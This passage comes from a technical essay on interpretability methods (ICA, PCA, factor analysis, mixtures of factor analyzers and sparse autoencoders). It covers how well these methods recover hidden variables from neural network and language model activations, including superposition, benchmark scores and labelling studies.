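ICA has a better chance, because the beliefs are independent across processes and are not Gaussian. But the two numbers within one belief depend on each other. Suppose there are two independent processes and the context always reveals the state, so that each belief is at one of the three corners of its triangle with equal probability. After whitening, the excess kurtosis is −1.5 along every direction in the plane of either triangle, and −0.75 along a direction halfway between the planes. FastICA with the kurtosis contrast maximizes the absolute excess kurtosis, so it finds the two planes. Within each plane, its random starting directions determine which pair of perpendicular axes it returns. The same is true of less certain beliefs if the process is symmetric in its three states.

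A further step could group the components by plane, using the average of Sᵢ²Sⱼ², which Oyama and colleagues used to measure dependence. This average is 0.5 for two components in the same plane and 1 for two in different planes. Varimax would fail here because it maximizes kurtosis, which would put its axes halfway between the planes.

One variable of the structured model can therefore correspond to two components, neither of which means much alone. A single component of a belief is a contrast, such as "state 1 rather than 2 or 3", and a different rotation gives a different, equally valid contrast. Ten factors explain the activations in these networks almost perfectly, but it would be wrong to infer that the model has ten variables.

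### When the factors depend on one another

In a second experiment, Shai and colleagues linked the processes in a chain, so that the symbol one process emits selects the rule by which the next one runs. An observer who sees the symbols knows which rule applies and can still update each belief separately without losing information. The processes are conditionally independent given the tokens. Just 10 dimensions again explained 95 per cent of the variance in the trained network's activations.

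This result is a problem for the second premise, that the variables are independent. The beliefs in a chain can be correlated across contexts, because earlier symbols affect several of them. Factor analysis and ICA assume independence across the data set, but a network can have a clean factored representation of variables that are not independent.

A third experiment made the factored representation inadequate by replacing each token, with probability ε, with a different random token. A replaced token gives false information about all five processes, and nothing marks it as false, so the best beliefs about the processes are no longer independent. At every noise level up to ε = 0.5, the activations collapsed to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. At high noise levels, they later spread into more dimensions as the network learned to predict better. At ε = 0.2, they stayed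 close to ten dimensions, although that representation discards useful information.

Transformers therefore seem biased towards separate subspaces, even for somewhat dependent variables. This bias is less clear in other architectures. A recurrent network with 32 dimensions needed about 10 components, but one with 64 needed about 16. Shai and colleagues call the extrapolation to large language models plausible, but it remains a conjecture because all these networks were small and, in the main experiments, processed sequences of only eight tokens.

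### Concepts that occur together

In real text, many variables are correlated. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied the consequences using data with known variables and realistic correlations. Each variable records whether one of 10,000 common words appears in a passage from Wikipedia. They trained a small network to compress the 10,000 values into a much shorter vector and then reconstruct them.

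Overlap between two features' directions can be helpful if the features occur together, although it is usually thought to add error to the reading of each. In the extreme case where "December" and "Christmas" always appear in the same passages, a network can store both along one direction and read each without error, with half of each reading coming from the other word. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. Their network clustered words by topic when it had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when training penalized large weights.

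The months of the year formed a circle, with seasonal words near the months they occur with. PCA on the twelve month variables gave the same circle in the raw data, before any network was involved. A circle takes two components, so PCA would reduce the twelve variables to two contrasts between seasons, which might be easy to label but would not correspond to individual months.

Correlation also stops PCA from separating variables that occupy perpendicular subspaces, like the ones Shai and colleagues found. If two variables lie along perpendicular axes, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.5, PCA returns their sum and difference instead of the variables themselves. Factor analysis has a similar problem, because uncorrelated mixtures of the correlated factors give the same covariance matrix.

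ICA can't return two correlated variables exactly either, because whitening makes all its scores uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.5, the unavoidable error is as small as in the earlier example of verbal and numerical ability, where each uncorrelated factor stayed close to one ability. At a correlation of 0.9, the best uncorrelated scores have a correlation of only 0.85 with their own variable and 0.53 with the other, so they are no longer good substitutes. Violations of the second premise therefore do the most damage to closely related concepts, which an interpreter may particularly want to tell apart.

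### More features than coordinates

Superposition is a more basic obstacle, because it limits how many variables a method can return. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts features as superposed only if their directions overlap and a single decoder of some specified kind can still read each feature to within a stated tolerance. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) assumes that there are far more features than neurons, but that the number of features active on any input is far smaller than the number of neurons.

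For an activation with d = 768 coordinates, as in the smallest version of GPT-2, PCA and standard ICA return at most 768 components. The usual limit for factor analysis comes from counting parameters. The covariance matrix has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries. A model with k factors has dk loadings and d noise variances, less the k(k − 1)/2 angles that rotation leaves free. Requiring the model to have no more parameters than the matrix has entries gives

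(d − k)² ≥ d + k

With d = 768, the largest k that satisfies this is 729. Factor analysis therefore allows slightly fewer components than PCA, because it spends 768 parameters on private noise. (A mixture of factor analyzers, which fits a separate model to each region of activation space, can return more in total.)

Suppose the layer represents 7,680 independent features, ten per coordinate, and each input activates about 20 of them with value 1. If the feature directions are spread as evenly as possible, the squared cosine between two of them averages about 0.0012, which corresponds to an angle of 88 degrees. Projecting the activation onto a feature's direction gives that feature's value plus interference from the other active features. The interference has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the projection is near 1 when the feature is present and near 0 when it is absent, and a threshold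 separates most cases.

Without a threshold, even the best linear reading explains only 10 per cent of the feature's variance. The feature is absent from 99.7 per cent of inputs, and the interference affects nearly all inputs. In general, when N uncorrelated features with equal variance share d coordinates, linear readings explain d/N of their variance on average. Linear readings can explain more when the features' values are correlated, as with "December" and "Christmas".

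ICA might still find some of the true directions in this example. The excess kurtosis is about 3.9 along a feature's direction and 0.15 along a random one, a difference that FastICA could detect. But FastICA can return at most a tenth of the features, and which ones it finds would depend on its starting directions.

Methods that assume sparse features can in principle recover all of them. Klindt and colleagues cite a condition from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements: with K of N features active, the number of coordinates must exceed K log(N/K), up to a constant factor. K log(N/K) is 119 for the example above, well below the 768 coordinates available, and would be 921 with 100 active features out of a million. Shi and colleagues report that reading back every combination of active features with a single linear map requires a width nearly quadratic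 in the number of features active at once.

The theory does not settle whether real layers are in superposition. According to Hänni and colleagues, PCA and its relatives make most sense if a layer has at most as many features as coordinates, and sparse autoencoders if it has more. They propose resetting the weights on either side of one layer, retraining only those weights, and checking which kind of method finds the same features before and after. Superposition was unnecessary in the networks of Shai and colleagues because there were only five processes and all five mattered at every token.

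Overlap also matters for interventions, because raising one feature changes the readings of all the features whose directions overlap with its own. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) found that the directions in a sparse autoencoder became nearly orthogonal only when training explicitly rewarded it.

### Why activations might be linear in the hidden variables

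So far the evidence for the first premise comes from examples and small networks. Klindt and colleagues also argue for it theoretically, based on a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues. The theorem shows that, under certain conditions, if a network minimizes its classification loss, the activation that feeds its final linear classifier is a linear function of the hidden variables.

If so, the activation is a matrix times the hidden variables, as in the ICA model, and the remaining task is to undo the matrix. But the theorem has demanding assumptions:

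- Training reaches the global minimum of the loss.
- The data come from a particular process in which each class clusters around its own point.
- The hidden variables lie on a sphere.
- There are as many hidden variables as the activation has dimensions.

The last assumption rules out superposition. The sphere also conflicts with the second premise, independence, because the squared coordinates of a point on a sphere have a fixed sum. If the points were spread evenly over the sphere, their distribution would be the same under every rotation, and ICA could not identify any axes. The theorem therefore supports linearity but not the independence that ICA relies on. It also applies only to the activation that feeds the classifier, whereas interpretability researchers often study earlier layers.

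Klindt and colleagues raise two further difficulties for linearity. First, some variables, such as the orientation of an object, are circular and don't fit naturally on a single straight axis. Second, adding up the vectors for simple concepts loses track of which concepts belong together, which is known as the binding problem. For example, the vectors for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" have the same sum whether the scene contains a blue triangle and a red square or a red triangle and a blue square. A network that can tell these scenes apart must represent something more than this sum, perhaps a separate variable for each combination. There may therefore be more variables than simple concepts.

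### Features of the activations and features of the model

Even if activations were a linear mixture of independent variables, those might not be the variables the network computes with. Chughtai and Bushnaq make this objection in Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025). They direct it mainly at sparse autoencoders, but it applies to any method that decomposes the activations of one layer in isolation:

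1. Such a method chooses its directions using only the statistics of the activations.
2. Some of the structure in those statistics comes from the data, and the network makes no use of it.
3. Some of the structure of the network's computation does not appear in those statistics.

They conclude that the method is likely to find features of the activations, which describe how the activations vary, and to miss features of the model, which its later layers use.

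PCA, factor analysis and ICA all fit the first premise by definition. For the second, Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a network with two inputs that always fall on a complicated curve. The network treats the inputs as unrelated, but anyone who studies its activations will find the curve and may think it important. The circle of months may be a real example, since PCA finds it even in raw data that no network has processed.

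Their main example for the third premise is a layer of ten neurons that together approximate x². The next layer reads only one direction out of ten, and nothing in the activations singles it out. A smaller version is easy to check. Let two neurons compute

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, −x)

and let the output be h₁ + h₂, which is |x|. If x takes all values between −1 and 1 equally often, PCA's first component is (1, −1)/√2, with 80 per cent of the variance, and its scores are proportional to x. Changing the activation along this direction has no effect on the output. The network uses only (1, 1)/√2, which has the other 20 per cent.

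Another of their examples involves four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. A sparse method would give each object its own feature, because then only one feature is active at a time. But later layers might read colour and shape separately. This resembles the four equally likely points from earlier, for which Varimax returns the sparse axes and FastICA the independent ones. The activations are the same whether later layers read colour and shape, which would make the independent axes right, or respond only to particular objects, which would make them wrong.

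An obvious reply is to intervene on a component and check whether the output changes as predicted. If it does, the network uses that component. This addresses the second premise fairly well, since an intervention can expose structure that the network ignores. It is less effective for the third, because changing a direction close to one the network uses will also change the output. A successful intervention therefore does not show that the decomposition is exactly right. Interventions also test only components already found, and do not show how to find others.

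Some readers of the essay replied that the exact decomposition matters less than Chughtai and Bushnaq suppose. They argued that it is useful to know that a network represents red squares, even if it computes with "red" and "square" separately, and that one can recover the effect of "red" by combining the effects of red squares and red circles. The counter-reply was that the same is true of individual neurons, which describe the activations perfectly but are often hard to interpret, and that if researchers have to study later layers to work out how the pieces combine, the activations alone were not enough. This counter-reply is convincing if the goal is to reverse-engineer the computation, but less so if the goal is to detect whether a concept is present, since a readable component may be enough for that.

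The authors agree that their argument is not decisive, and recommend adding information from other layers, gradients or weights. Hänni and colleagues describe a simple way to do this for PCA-like methods, and Graziani and colleagues applied it to a vision network. The method multiplies each direction's singular value, which measures how spread out the activations are along it, by the average rate at which the output changes along that direction. For the two-neuron network, this gives (1, −1)/√2 a value of zero and ranks (1, 1)/√2 first. But if moving along a direction raises the output for half of the inputs and lowers it for the other half, the average can be zero even though the network depends on that direction. The method also only reorders the directions it starts with, so if the network uses a mixture of two components, neither the original ranking nor the new one will contain the right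 direction.

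## Mixtures of factor analyzers and the recovery of causal variables

Shafran and colleagues used interchange interventions to test a mixture of factor analyzers on the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. This variant of factor analysis divides activation space into regions and fits a small factor analysis in each. It recovered causal variables better than PCA in most of their tests, but because a mixture also clusters the activations, the improvement may come from clustering rather than factor analysis.

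### The mixture model

A mixture has K regions. Region k has a weight πₖ (the share of activations that belong to it), a centre μₖ, and a matrix Wₖ of loadings for its own R factors. To generate an activation, the model picks a region at random according to the weights and then computes

x = μₖ + Wₖz + e

The factors z and the private noise e are Gaussian, as in ordinary factor analysis, and all regions share one noise matrix Ψ. The density of an activation is therefore a weighted sum of Gaussian densities:

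p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ)

To decompose an activation, Shafran and colleagues first use Bayes' rule to find the probability that each region produced it, called the region's responsibility, πₖ N(x; μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ) / p(x). They then subtract the region's centre and apply the usual formula for factor scores to the remainder. The result is a position, which identifies the region, plus an offset within that region, Wₖẑₖ.

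Suppose an activation has two coordinates and comes from one of two equally common regions, A and B. Region A has centre (10, 0) and one factor with loadings (0, 2). Region B has centre (0, 10) and one factor with loadings (2, 0). The noise variance is 1 in each coordinate. For the activation (10, 3), region A's responsibility is almost 1, because the point is far more likely under A than under B. Subtracting A's centre leaves (0, 3), so the factor score is (2 × 3)/(1 + 4) = 1.2 and the offset from the centre is 1.2 × (0, 2) = (0, 2.4). The mixture therefore reconstructs the activation as (10, 2.4) and treats the remaining 0.6 in the second coordinate as noise.

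PCA on the same data returns two components, (1, −1)/√2, which explains 95 per cent of the variance, and (1, 1)/√2. The first mostly indicates which region an activation is in. Both factors contribute to both components, so neither component isolates a factor. The mixture describes this two-dimensional space with four vectors (two centres and two loading vectors), whereas PCA can use only two.

The mixture also relaxes the first premise of the argument for factor analysis, that activations are a linear mixture of hidden variables. According to *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (2012), such models approximate curved surfaces with linear pieces. For example, a mixture could cover the circle of months with several short, nearly straight segments. Mutually exclusive values of a variable, such as the language of a text, can also correspond to separate regions. Within each region, though, the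 model still assumes independent factors and private noise.

### Fitting the regions

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 large mixtures on activations from two layers of each language model, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten factors per region. They chose the starting centres with K-means, a clustering algorithm that alternates between assigning each activation to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its activations. The weights were initially equal, the loadings were random, and Ψ was the identity matrix. Gradient descent then adjusted all of these together to maximize the likelihood, so the final regions can differ from the K-means clusters. Random starting centres often led to poor solutions.

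The resulting regions varied in breadth. A broad region in Llama covered film and television genres, and its loadings distinguished fantasy, television series and detective stories. A narrow one covered the single token "National" in different contexts, with separate loadings for sports leagues and committees. Gemma had a larger share of narrow regions than Llama, whose regions were mostly broad. Neighbouring regions often had related meanings. For example, separate regions for happiness and surprise lay in a larger neighbourhood of emotions.

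Rebuilding each activation from its nearest K-means centre alone gave 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared error of a mixture with the same number of regions. Adding ten local factors therefore removed only about a quarter to a third of the error, and the mixture has to treat the rest as noise private to single coordinates. Most of the variation within a region seems unlikely to be private in this way, and with more factors, some of it would probably turn out to be shared.

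### Subspaces instead of single loadings

Neither ordinary factor analysis nor a mixture of factor analyzers can determine the rotation of the factors, which stays arbitrary within each region of the mixture. Shafran and colleagues therefore treat the subspace spanned by a region's loadings as meaningful, rather than any single loading vector. The offset Wₖẑₖ doesn't depend on the rotation, so it can be interpreted as a whole.

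They nevertheless labelled individual loadings too. They sampled 50 regions from each mixture and had GPT-5-mini look for a pattern in the 12 contexts with the highest scores on a loading, and separately in the 12 with the lowest. The possible labels were "semantic", "syntactic" and "no pattern". Both GPT-5-mini and the human annotators rarely chose "no pattern", but the annotators often disagreed about the label, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.29 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

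Readable loadings do not show that the mixture found the right axes. If a region's activations all concern film genres, the two ends of almost any direction in its subspace may have recognizable themes. One could check this by rotating the loadings at random and labelling them again. If the new labels are just as clear, the readability comes from the subspace rather than the choice of axes. An ICA rotation within each region could then test whether some axes are better than others.

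### How the benchmark tests for a causal variable

Shafran and colleagues evaluated their method on two tasks from MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. MIB treats a decomposition as a set of features (for PCA, the components), some of which may carry a given causal variable. It first uses pairs of training inputs to learn a mask that selects the features to swap. It then runs interchange interventions on new pairs, replacing the selected features' values in the run on a base input with their values from the run on a source input.

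The first task comes from RAVEL, a data set about cities. Its causal variables are a city's continent, country and language. If the base input is "Paris is on the continent of" and the source is a sentence about Tokyo, swapping the continent should change the answer to "Asia". The same swap should not change the answer when the base input asks for the language of Paris. Half of the base inputs ask about the swapped attribute and half about another one, so a method can't do well by transferring everything about the source city.

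This balance also sets a high baseline, because a swap that does nothing is correct whenever the answer should stay the same. That includes every pair in the second half and any pair in which the two cities have the same value. In Llama's last layer, SAE features score 62.6 per cent for continent, 55.9 for language and 50.7 for country. These scores are probably close to the baseline, because a change to the city's token that late has little or no way to affect the output.

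The second task uses multiple-choice questions with four options, such as a question about the colour of a box the prompt has just described. The causal variable is the position of the correct option. If the correct answer is fourth in the base input and second in the source, the swap should make the language model give the letter of the second option in the base input. In some pairs, the two inputs label their options with different letters, so copying the source's letter would give the wrong answer.

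Mueller and colleagues compare PCA and SAEs with two other methods. One applies the mask directly to the activation's coordinates. The other, distributed alignment search (DAS), from earlier work by Geiger and colleagues, trains its directions to make the swaps succeed. PCA, SAEs and the mixture find their features without supervision, but learning a mask requires knowing what the output should be. A high score therefore shows that the decomposition contains suitable features, but not that an investigator could have found them without a hypothesis.

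### The scores

The table gives interchange intervention accuracy at the best layer, in per cent. Shafran and colleagues took the scores for the other methods from the benchmark. The whole-vector column gives the result of swapping the entire activation, and comes directly from Mueller and colleagues.

| Task | Whole vector | PCA | SAE | Mixture | Masked coordinates | DAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
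| Gemma, continent | 62 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56 | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 57 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77 | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 62 | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57 | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 53 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
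| Llama, multiple choice | 68 | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beats PCA in seven of the eight settings and loses on multiple choice in Llama. Its narrow win on multiple choice in Gemma is doubtful, because Mueller and colleagues report 81 for PCA there, not 77.9.

On RAVEL, the mixture's advantage over PCA is more impressive when scores are compared with the floor. PCA's scores for language and country are within about three points of the floor, so it found almost nothing, while the mixture's are nine to twelve points above it. On multiple choice, neither method improves much on swapping the whole vector, and the layer matters far more than the method. Between Gemma's layers 16 and 17, the mixture's score rises from 36 to 80 and PCA's from 37 to 78.

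The comparison favours the mixtures in some respects. For these tests, Shafran and colleagues trained small mixtures on the benchmark's own training data instead of using their large ones. The small mixtures had 25 or 50 regions of 10 or 20 factors for RAVEL, and 100 or 250 regions of 25 or 50 factors for multiple choice. They reported the best combination on the validation data, which makes the scores slightly optimistic. The SAEs were general-purpose and were not fitted to the task.

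PCA also used the task's training data, but Mueller and colleagues suspect that the multiple-choice task's 100 or so examples were too few for it. The mixture has the same problem, because each of its 100 regions can contain only a handful of activations, too few to determine 25 factors.

Some of the RAVEL scores are also hard to explain. In Llama, the mixture scores 80 on continent at the first layer and 82 at the last, compared with 54 and 63 for SAE features. One would expect the city's continent to be easiest to isolate at a layer in between, after the network has identified the city and before it has computed an answer. Checking which regions the mask selects at each layer might show whether the swaps transfer the continent or push the output towards the right answer in some other way.

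Masking the raw coordinates beats masking principal components in seven of the eight settings. Private noise and sparse loadings both require individual coordinates of the residual stream to be special. If the coordinates were arbitrary, we would not expect them to do better than PCA's axes. But PCA's axes may be poor ones to mask, so a fairer control would mask the coordinates after a random rotation.

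Mueller and colleagues also looked for the carry variable in two-digit addition, a task on which Shafran and colleagues did not test the mixture. PCA reached 44 per cent in Gemma and 56 in Llama, and even DAS reached only 35 and 65. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the language models may not compute a carry at all, or may represent it nonlinearly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the same benchmark, reports substantial improvements from nonlinear methods. The mixture is also nonlinear, because the responsibilities are not a linear function of the activation, and this could explain part of its advantage.

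### Clusters or factors?

Shafran and colleagues repeated the Gemma tests with a mask that could select only centres, to find out which part of the mixture holds the causal variables. With this mask, a swap changes the region's centre but not the offset. The RAVEL scores barely changed, at 86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country. The multiple-choice score fell from 80 to 39, so the position of the correct option must depend heavily on the offsets.

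The RAVEL result suggests that the mixture outperforms PCA because of its clustering. But the loadings also help determine which region an activation belongs to, so K-means clusters alone might not do as well.

On multiple choice, where the factors do matter, the mixture does not clearly outperform PCA, so the scores do not establish that factors recover causal variables better than principal components do. The PCA scores in the table also come from another team's runs, with different training choices. A more direct test would fit a single factor analysis to the whole space and compare it with PCA, using the same training data and number of components for both.

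The scores may also depend on the rotation that training reached, because the mask selects individual loadings and their axes are arbitrary. If a causal variable lies diagonally between two loadings, the mask must either exclude both or include both, along with whatever else they carry. The scores may therefore understate what the subspace contains. Training DAS inside a region's subspace would avoid this problem.

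None of these tests isolates the effect of giving each activation dimension its own noise variance, which is what distinguishes factor analysis from probabilistic PCA. A comparison with a mixture of probabilistic PCAs would do so, because that model has the same kind of regions and local subspaces but lacks the separate variances. Shafran and colleagues note that the noise model is the main difference between the two methods, but they do not report this comparison. Their results are therefore good evidence for describing activations with regions and subspaces, but much weaker evidence for including separate noise variances.

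### Interpretability and steering

Shafran and colleagues also compared how much of an activation's decomposition a person can understand. They wrote each activation as a sum of vectors. The mixture uses two vectors, the centre and the offset, and an SAE uses one for each active feature. The interpretability fraction is the total length of the vectors judged interpretable, divided by the total length of all the vectors. Over 50 activations per method, it averaged 0.96 for the mixture and 0.29 for SAEs.

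However, they used different criteria for the two methods. An SAE feature counted as interpretable if a language model judged its published description relevant to the context. The model's judgements agreed substantially with those of graduate students. For the mixture's offset, graduate students compared the activation with its ten nearest neighbours in the region's subspace and with the ten farthest points. The offset counted as interpretable if the activation shared a concept with its neighbours that was absent or much weaker among the distant points. This test doesn't use a description, so only SAE features can fail because of a bad one.

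The measure also gives long vectors more weight. In the two-region example, the centre has length 10 and the offset 2.4, so the fraction would be 0.81 even if only the centre were interpretable. A fairer test would apply the neighbour criterion to SAE features as well and report the centre and offset separately.

To steer the models, Shafran and colleagues moved activations part of the way towards a region's centre. GPT-4o mini then rated the resulting text for fluency and for how well it expressed the intended concept. In Gemma, the median combined score was roughly twice that of SAE features. In Llama, the combined score was about a third higher on average, except at layer 8. The text was on average slightly less fluent than with SAEs, so the gain came from expressing the concept more strongly. These experiments used only the centres, so they support clustering but provide no evidence that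 the factors are useful for steering.

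## How interpretable and useful the components are

An interchange intervention needs a proposed variable, such as a city's continent, and researchers don't have one for most of the hundreds or thousands of components in a layer. They therefore also measure whether people can say what a component responds to, and whether a few components are enough to detect or remove a concept. ICA has usually done better than PCA on these measures, and sometimes as well as sparse autoencoders. But some of the tests favour heavy-tailed components, which ICA tends to find. None of the main comparisons includes factor analysis.

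### Four measures

The most direct measure of interpretability is human labelling, in which an annotator looks at the inputs on which a component scores highest and tries to describe what they have in common. The result depends on what annotators see. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), raters judged written descriptions of single neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The human labels were most consistent in the last convolutional layer, conv5. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), people instead saw synthetic images designed to activate each neuron strongly. In conv5 and the layer after it, they could consistently interpret the images for fewer than 5 per cent of neurons.

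Automated explanation scoring uses a language model instead of a human annotator. The language model reads text on which a direction is active, writes a description of the direction, and uses it to predict the direction's activity on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. A direction with a clear meaning can still score badly if the language model fails to describe it. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues warn in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) that language models sometimes miss patterns that depend on neighbouring tokens. The score also does not measure a direction's effect on the network's output.

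Sparse probing starts from a known concept, such as whether a news article is about world affairs. It selects the k components whose average scores differ most between articles with and without the concept, trains a linear classifier on those components alone, and tests it on new articles. High accuracy shows that a linear classifier can detect the concept from a few components, but the network itself may not use that information.

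Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether one concept can be removed without disturbing others. Researchers train a classifier for each news topic, set the N components most associated with one topic to zero, and rebuild the activation. The TPP score is the damage to that topic's classifier minus the damage to the others. The score measures only the effect on these classifiers, so it does not show how the language model's own output would change.

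The earlier two-coordinate example shows what scores well on the last two measures. PCA returned the sum and difference of an elephant variable and a ball variable, and ICA returned each variable separately. Suppose each object appears in half of the pictures, independently of the other.

| Test | PCA | ICA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on elephants, best single component | 75% | 100% |
| Accuracy on elephants, both components | 100% | 100% |
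| Fall in elephant accuracy after removing one component | 25 points | 50 points |
| Fall in ball accuracy after removing the same component | 25 points | 0 points |
| TPP score | 0 points | 50 points |

When a probe can use both components, PCA and ICA perform equally well because each pair contains the same information. Sparse probing can therefore distinguish between two sets of axes for the same space only when k, the number of components the probe uses, is small.

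### Vision networks

In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison of PCA and ICA on a case with a known answer. They built 28 artificial edge filters that differed only in frequency, angle and phase (which side of an edge is dark). They fitted each method to the filters' activations and generated images for points along each component. PCA's components showed changes in frequency and phase but not in angle, while ICA's showed all three. They suggest that PCA missed the angle because its directions must be perpendicular.

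Dey and colleagues then looked in the first two layers of InceptionV1, another image classifier, for seven attributes that earlier work on its neurons had suggested, such as green/red contrast. With 16 components, ICA found all seven in both layers. PCA found five in the first layer and six in the second. But they interpreted the images themselves with these attributes in mind, and they warn of confirmation bias.

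In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) measured interpretability with a formula instead of human judges. Their interpretability index is the average similarity between the five images that activate a direction most. To check their similarity measure, they used it to predict which image people would pick in an earlier experiment on single neurons. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement reached 0.71 at best. Because agreement was better in early layers than in late ones, they studied an early layer of 256 neurons in a network trained on small photographs.

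One study compared the neurons with directions from PCA, ICA, non-negative matrix factorization, a sparse autoencoder and K-means clustering. K-means scored highest, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the measure used. K-means groups similar activations, which in an early layer tend to come from images with similar colours and textures, and the measure gives higher scores to components whose images are similar in this way.

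Klindt and colleagues also found that clusters were more interpretable than neurons even in an untrained network, so at least some of the advantage must come from the images and the architecture rather than from training. Training shifted what the directions responded to from low-level properties such as colour towards object categories.

The most careful vision study with human participants compared PCA only with single neurons. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), 22 people saw two rows of images for each direction in AlexNet. One row showed images in order along the direction, and the other was a shuffled copy. Participants had to pick the row that changed coherently, and in every layer they did better on average with principal components than with neurons. However, a row can change coherently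 even when the direction mixes several concepts. PCA's sum of the elephant and ball variables might pass this test, since moving along it would gradually add both objects.

Dey and colleagues also found that 42 principal components explain 80 per cent of the variance in AlexNet's first fully connected layer, while explaining as much takes 2,782 neurons. PCA was bound to need fewer directions because it chooses them to capture as much variance as possible, but the size of the gap shows how widely the layer's variance is spread over neurons. In most layers, removing the largest components also reduced classification accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons. However, each of those components carries far more variance than a neuron does, so a fairer test would remove equal amounts of variance.

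### PCA, ICA and sparse autoencoders in small language models

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on small language models from the Pythia family. They compared the SAE features with directions from PCA and ICA, random directions and the residual stream's own coordinates, giving 150 directions per method an automated explanation score. Overall, the SAE features scored far higher, but their advantage shrank in deeper layers. In layer 4, ICA scored about as well as the SAE, and in the final layer the SAE had almost no advantage.

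They suggest that the decline may occur because SAEs work less well in later layers, or because the features there are too complex for the language model that describes them. Later features may also be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which the procedure does not measure.

ICA converged slowly, so Cunningham and colleagues fitted it to only about 4 million residual-stream activations, fewer than they used for PCA and the SAEs. That is still at least 3,900 activations per coordinate, so if the fit was poor, poor convergence is a more likely reason than lack of data. Liu and Han note that the comparison used a standard FastICA program without adapting it to language-model activations.

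A further experiment compared SAE features with principal components through interchange interventions. The language model completed sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The researchers copied in features or components from a run with a different name in place of Bob, and measured how closely the predictions matched those for the changed sentence. Reaching a given match took fewer SAE features than principal components, and smaller changes to the activation. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage.

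Copying every component from PCA, or from any other complete set of axes, would reproduce the activation exactly. An SAE can't always do this because it leaves some of the activation unexplained, and sparser SAEs were further from a perfect match. The SAE's advantage is that a few of its features carry most of what matters for the task. This is evidence about a structured model in the causal sense, which an automated explanation score is not. Cunningham and colleagues did not report the same experiment for ICA.

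### Labelling ICA components in larger language models

Liu and Han tested ICA on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They collected one million residual-stream activations per layer from general text and adjusted FastICA to converge more reliably. They fitted it separately to each layer and to the token embeddings.

To see how many components a person can understand, expert annotators labelled 50 converged components drawn at random from each language model. A component can have different meanings at its two ends, so they labelled the side with the strongest score. They read high-scoring examples, checked examples with weaker and opposite scores if the pattern was unclear, and wrote prompts that should or should not activate the component. The table shows how confident they were in their labels.

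| Language model | High | Medium | Low | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The annotators could label 142 of the 150 components. Most labels described a single word (54) or a short phrase (33), but some concerned the topic or structure of a longer text. One component in GPT-2 Small seemed to respond to video-game talk. It scored 21.5 on a sentence advising players to "save your ult for their engage" and 0.2 on a sentence of the same form about a dinner party.

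The prompts make these labels more convincing than ones based only on top examples. A second expert then wrote new prompts for all 127 high-confidence labels and found 121 supported and six partly supported. But this expert had seen the original labels, and checking a proposed label is easier than arriving at the same one independently.

A more serious limitation is that the audit had no control group. The annotators did not label PCA components, factor analysis loadings, SAE features or random directions under the same protocol, so the result does not show that ICA components are easier to label than any of these. Annotators can also have a high success rate when the axes are not meaningful. Shafran and colleagues' annotators rarely failed to find a pattern in the loadings of a mixture of factor analyzers, although the rotation of those loadings was arbitrary.

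Labels can also mislead readers who forget what information the network had. Liu and Han examined a paragraph containing the word "bank" four times, twice for a financial institution and twice for a riverside. At the last occurrence, GPT-2 Small still had strong components for finance and investment, although the sentence goes on to describe a bank of earth. The network processes text from left to right and had not yet reached "earth", so this was not a mistake. The components combined meaning with grammar and repetition, and no single component separated the two senses of "bank".

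### Probing, perturbation and overlap with SAEs

Liu and Han tested sparse probing on eight standard data sets, using two layers of each language model. ICA consistently did better than PCA, and about as well as publicly available SAEs. It also did better than ITDA, another way to build a dictionary of directions without heavy training. On one layer of Gemma, ICA did better than SAEs with reduced dictionaries.

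The comparison with PCA is the most relevant to the argument about factor analysis. Liu and Han let the classifier use the positive and negative sides of each ICA and PCA component separately. When both sets of components are complete, ICA's advantage at small k must come from its choice of axes. This supports the idea that non-Gaussian axes match human concepts better than high-variance axes. It doesn't show that the concepts are independent, since FastICA can find sparse variables that aren't independent.

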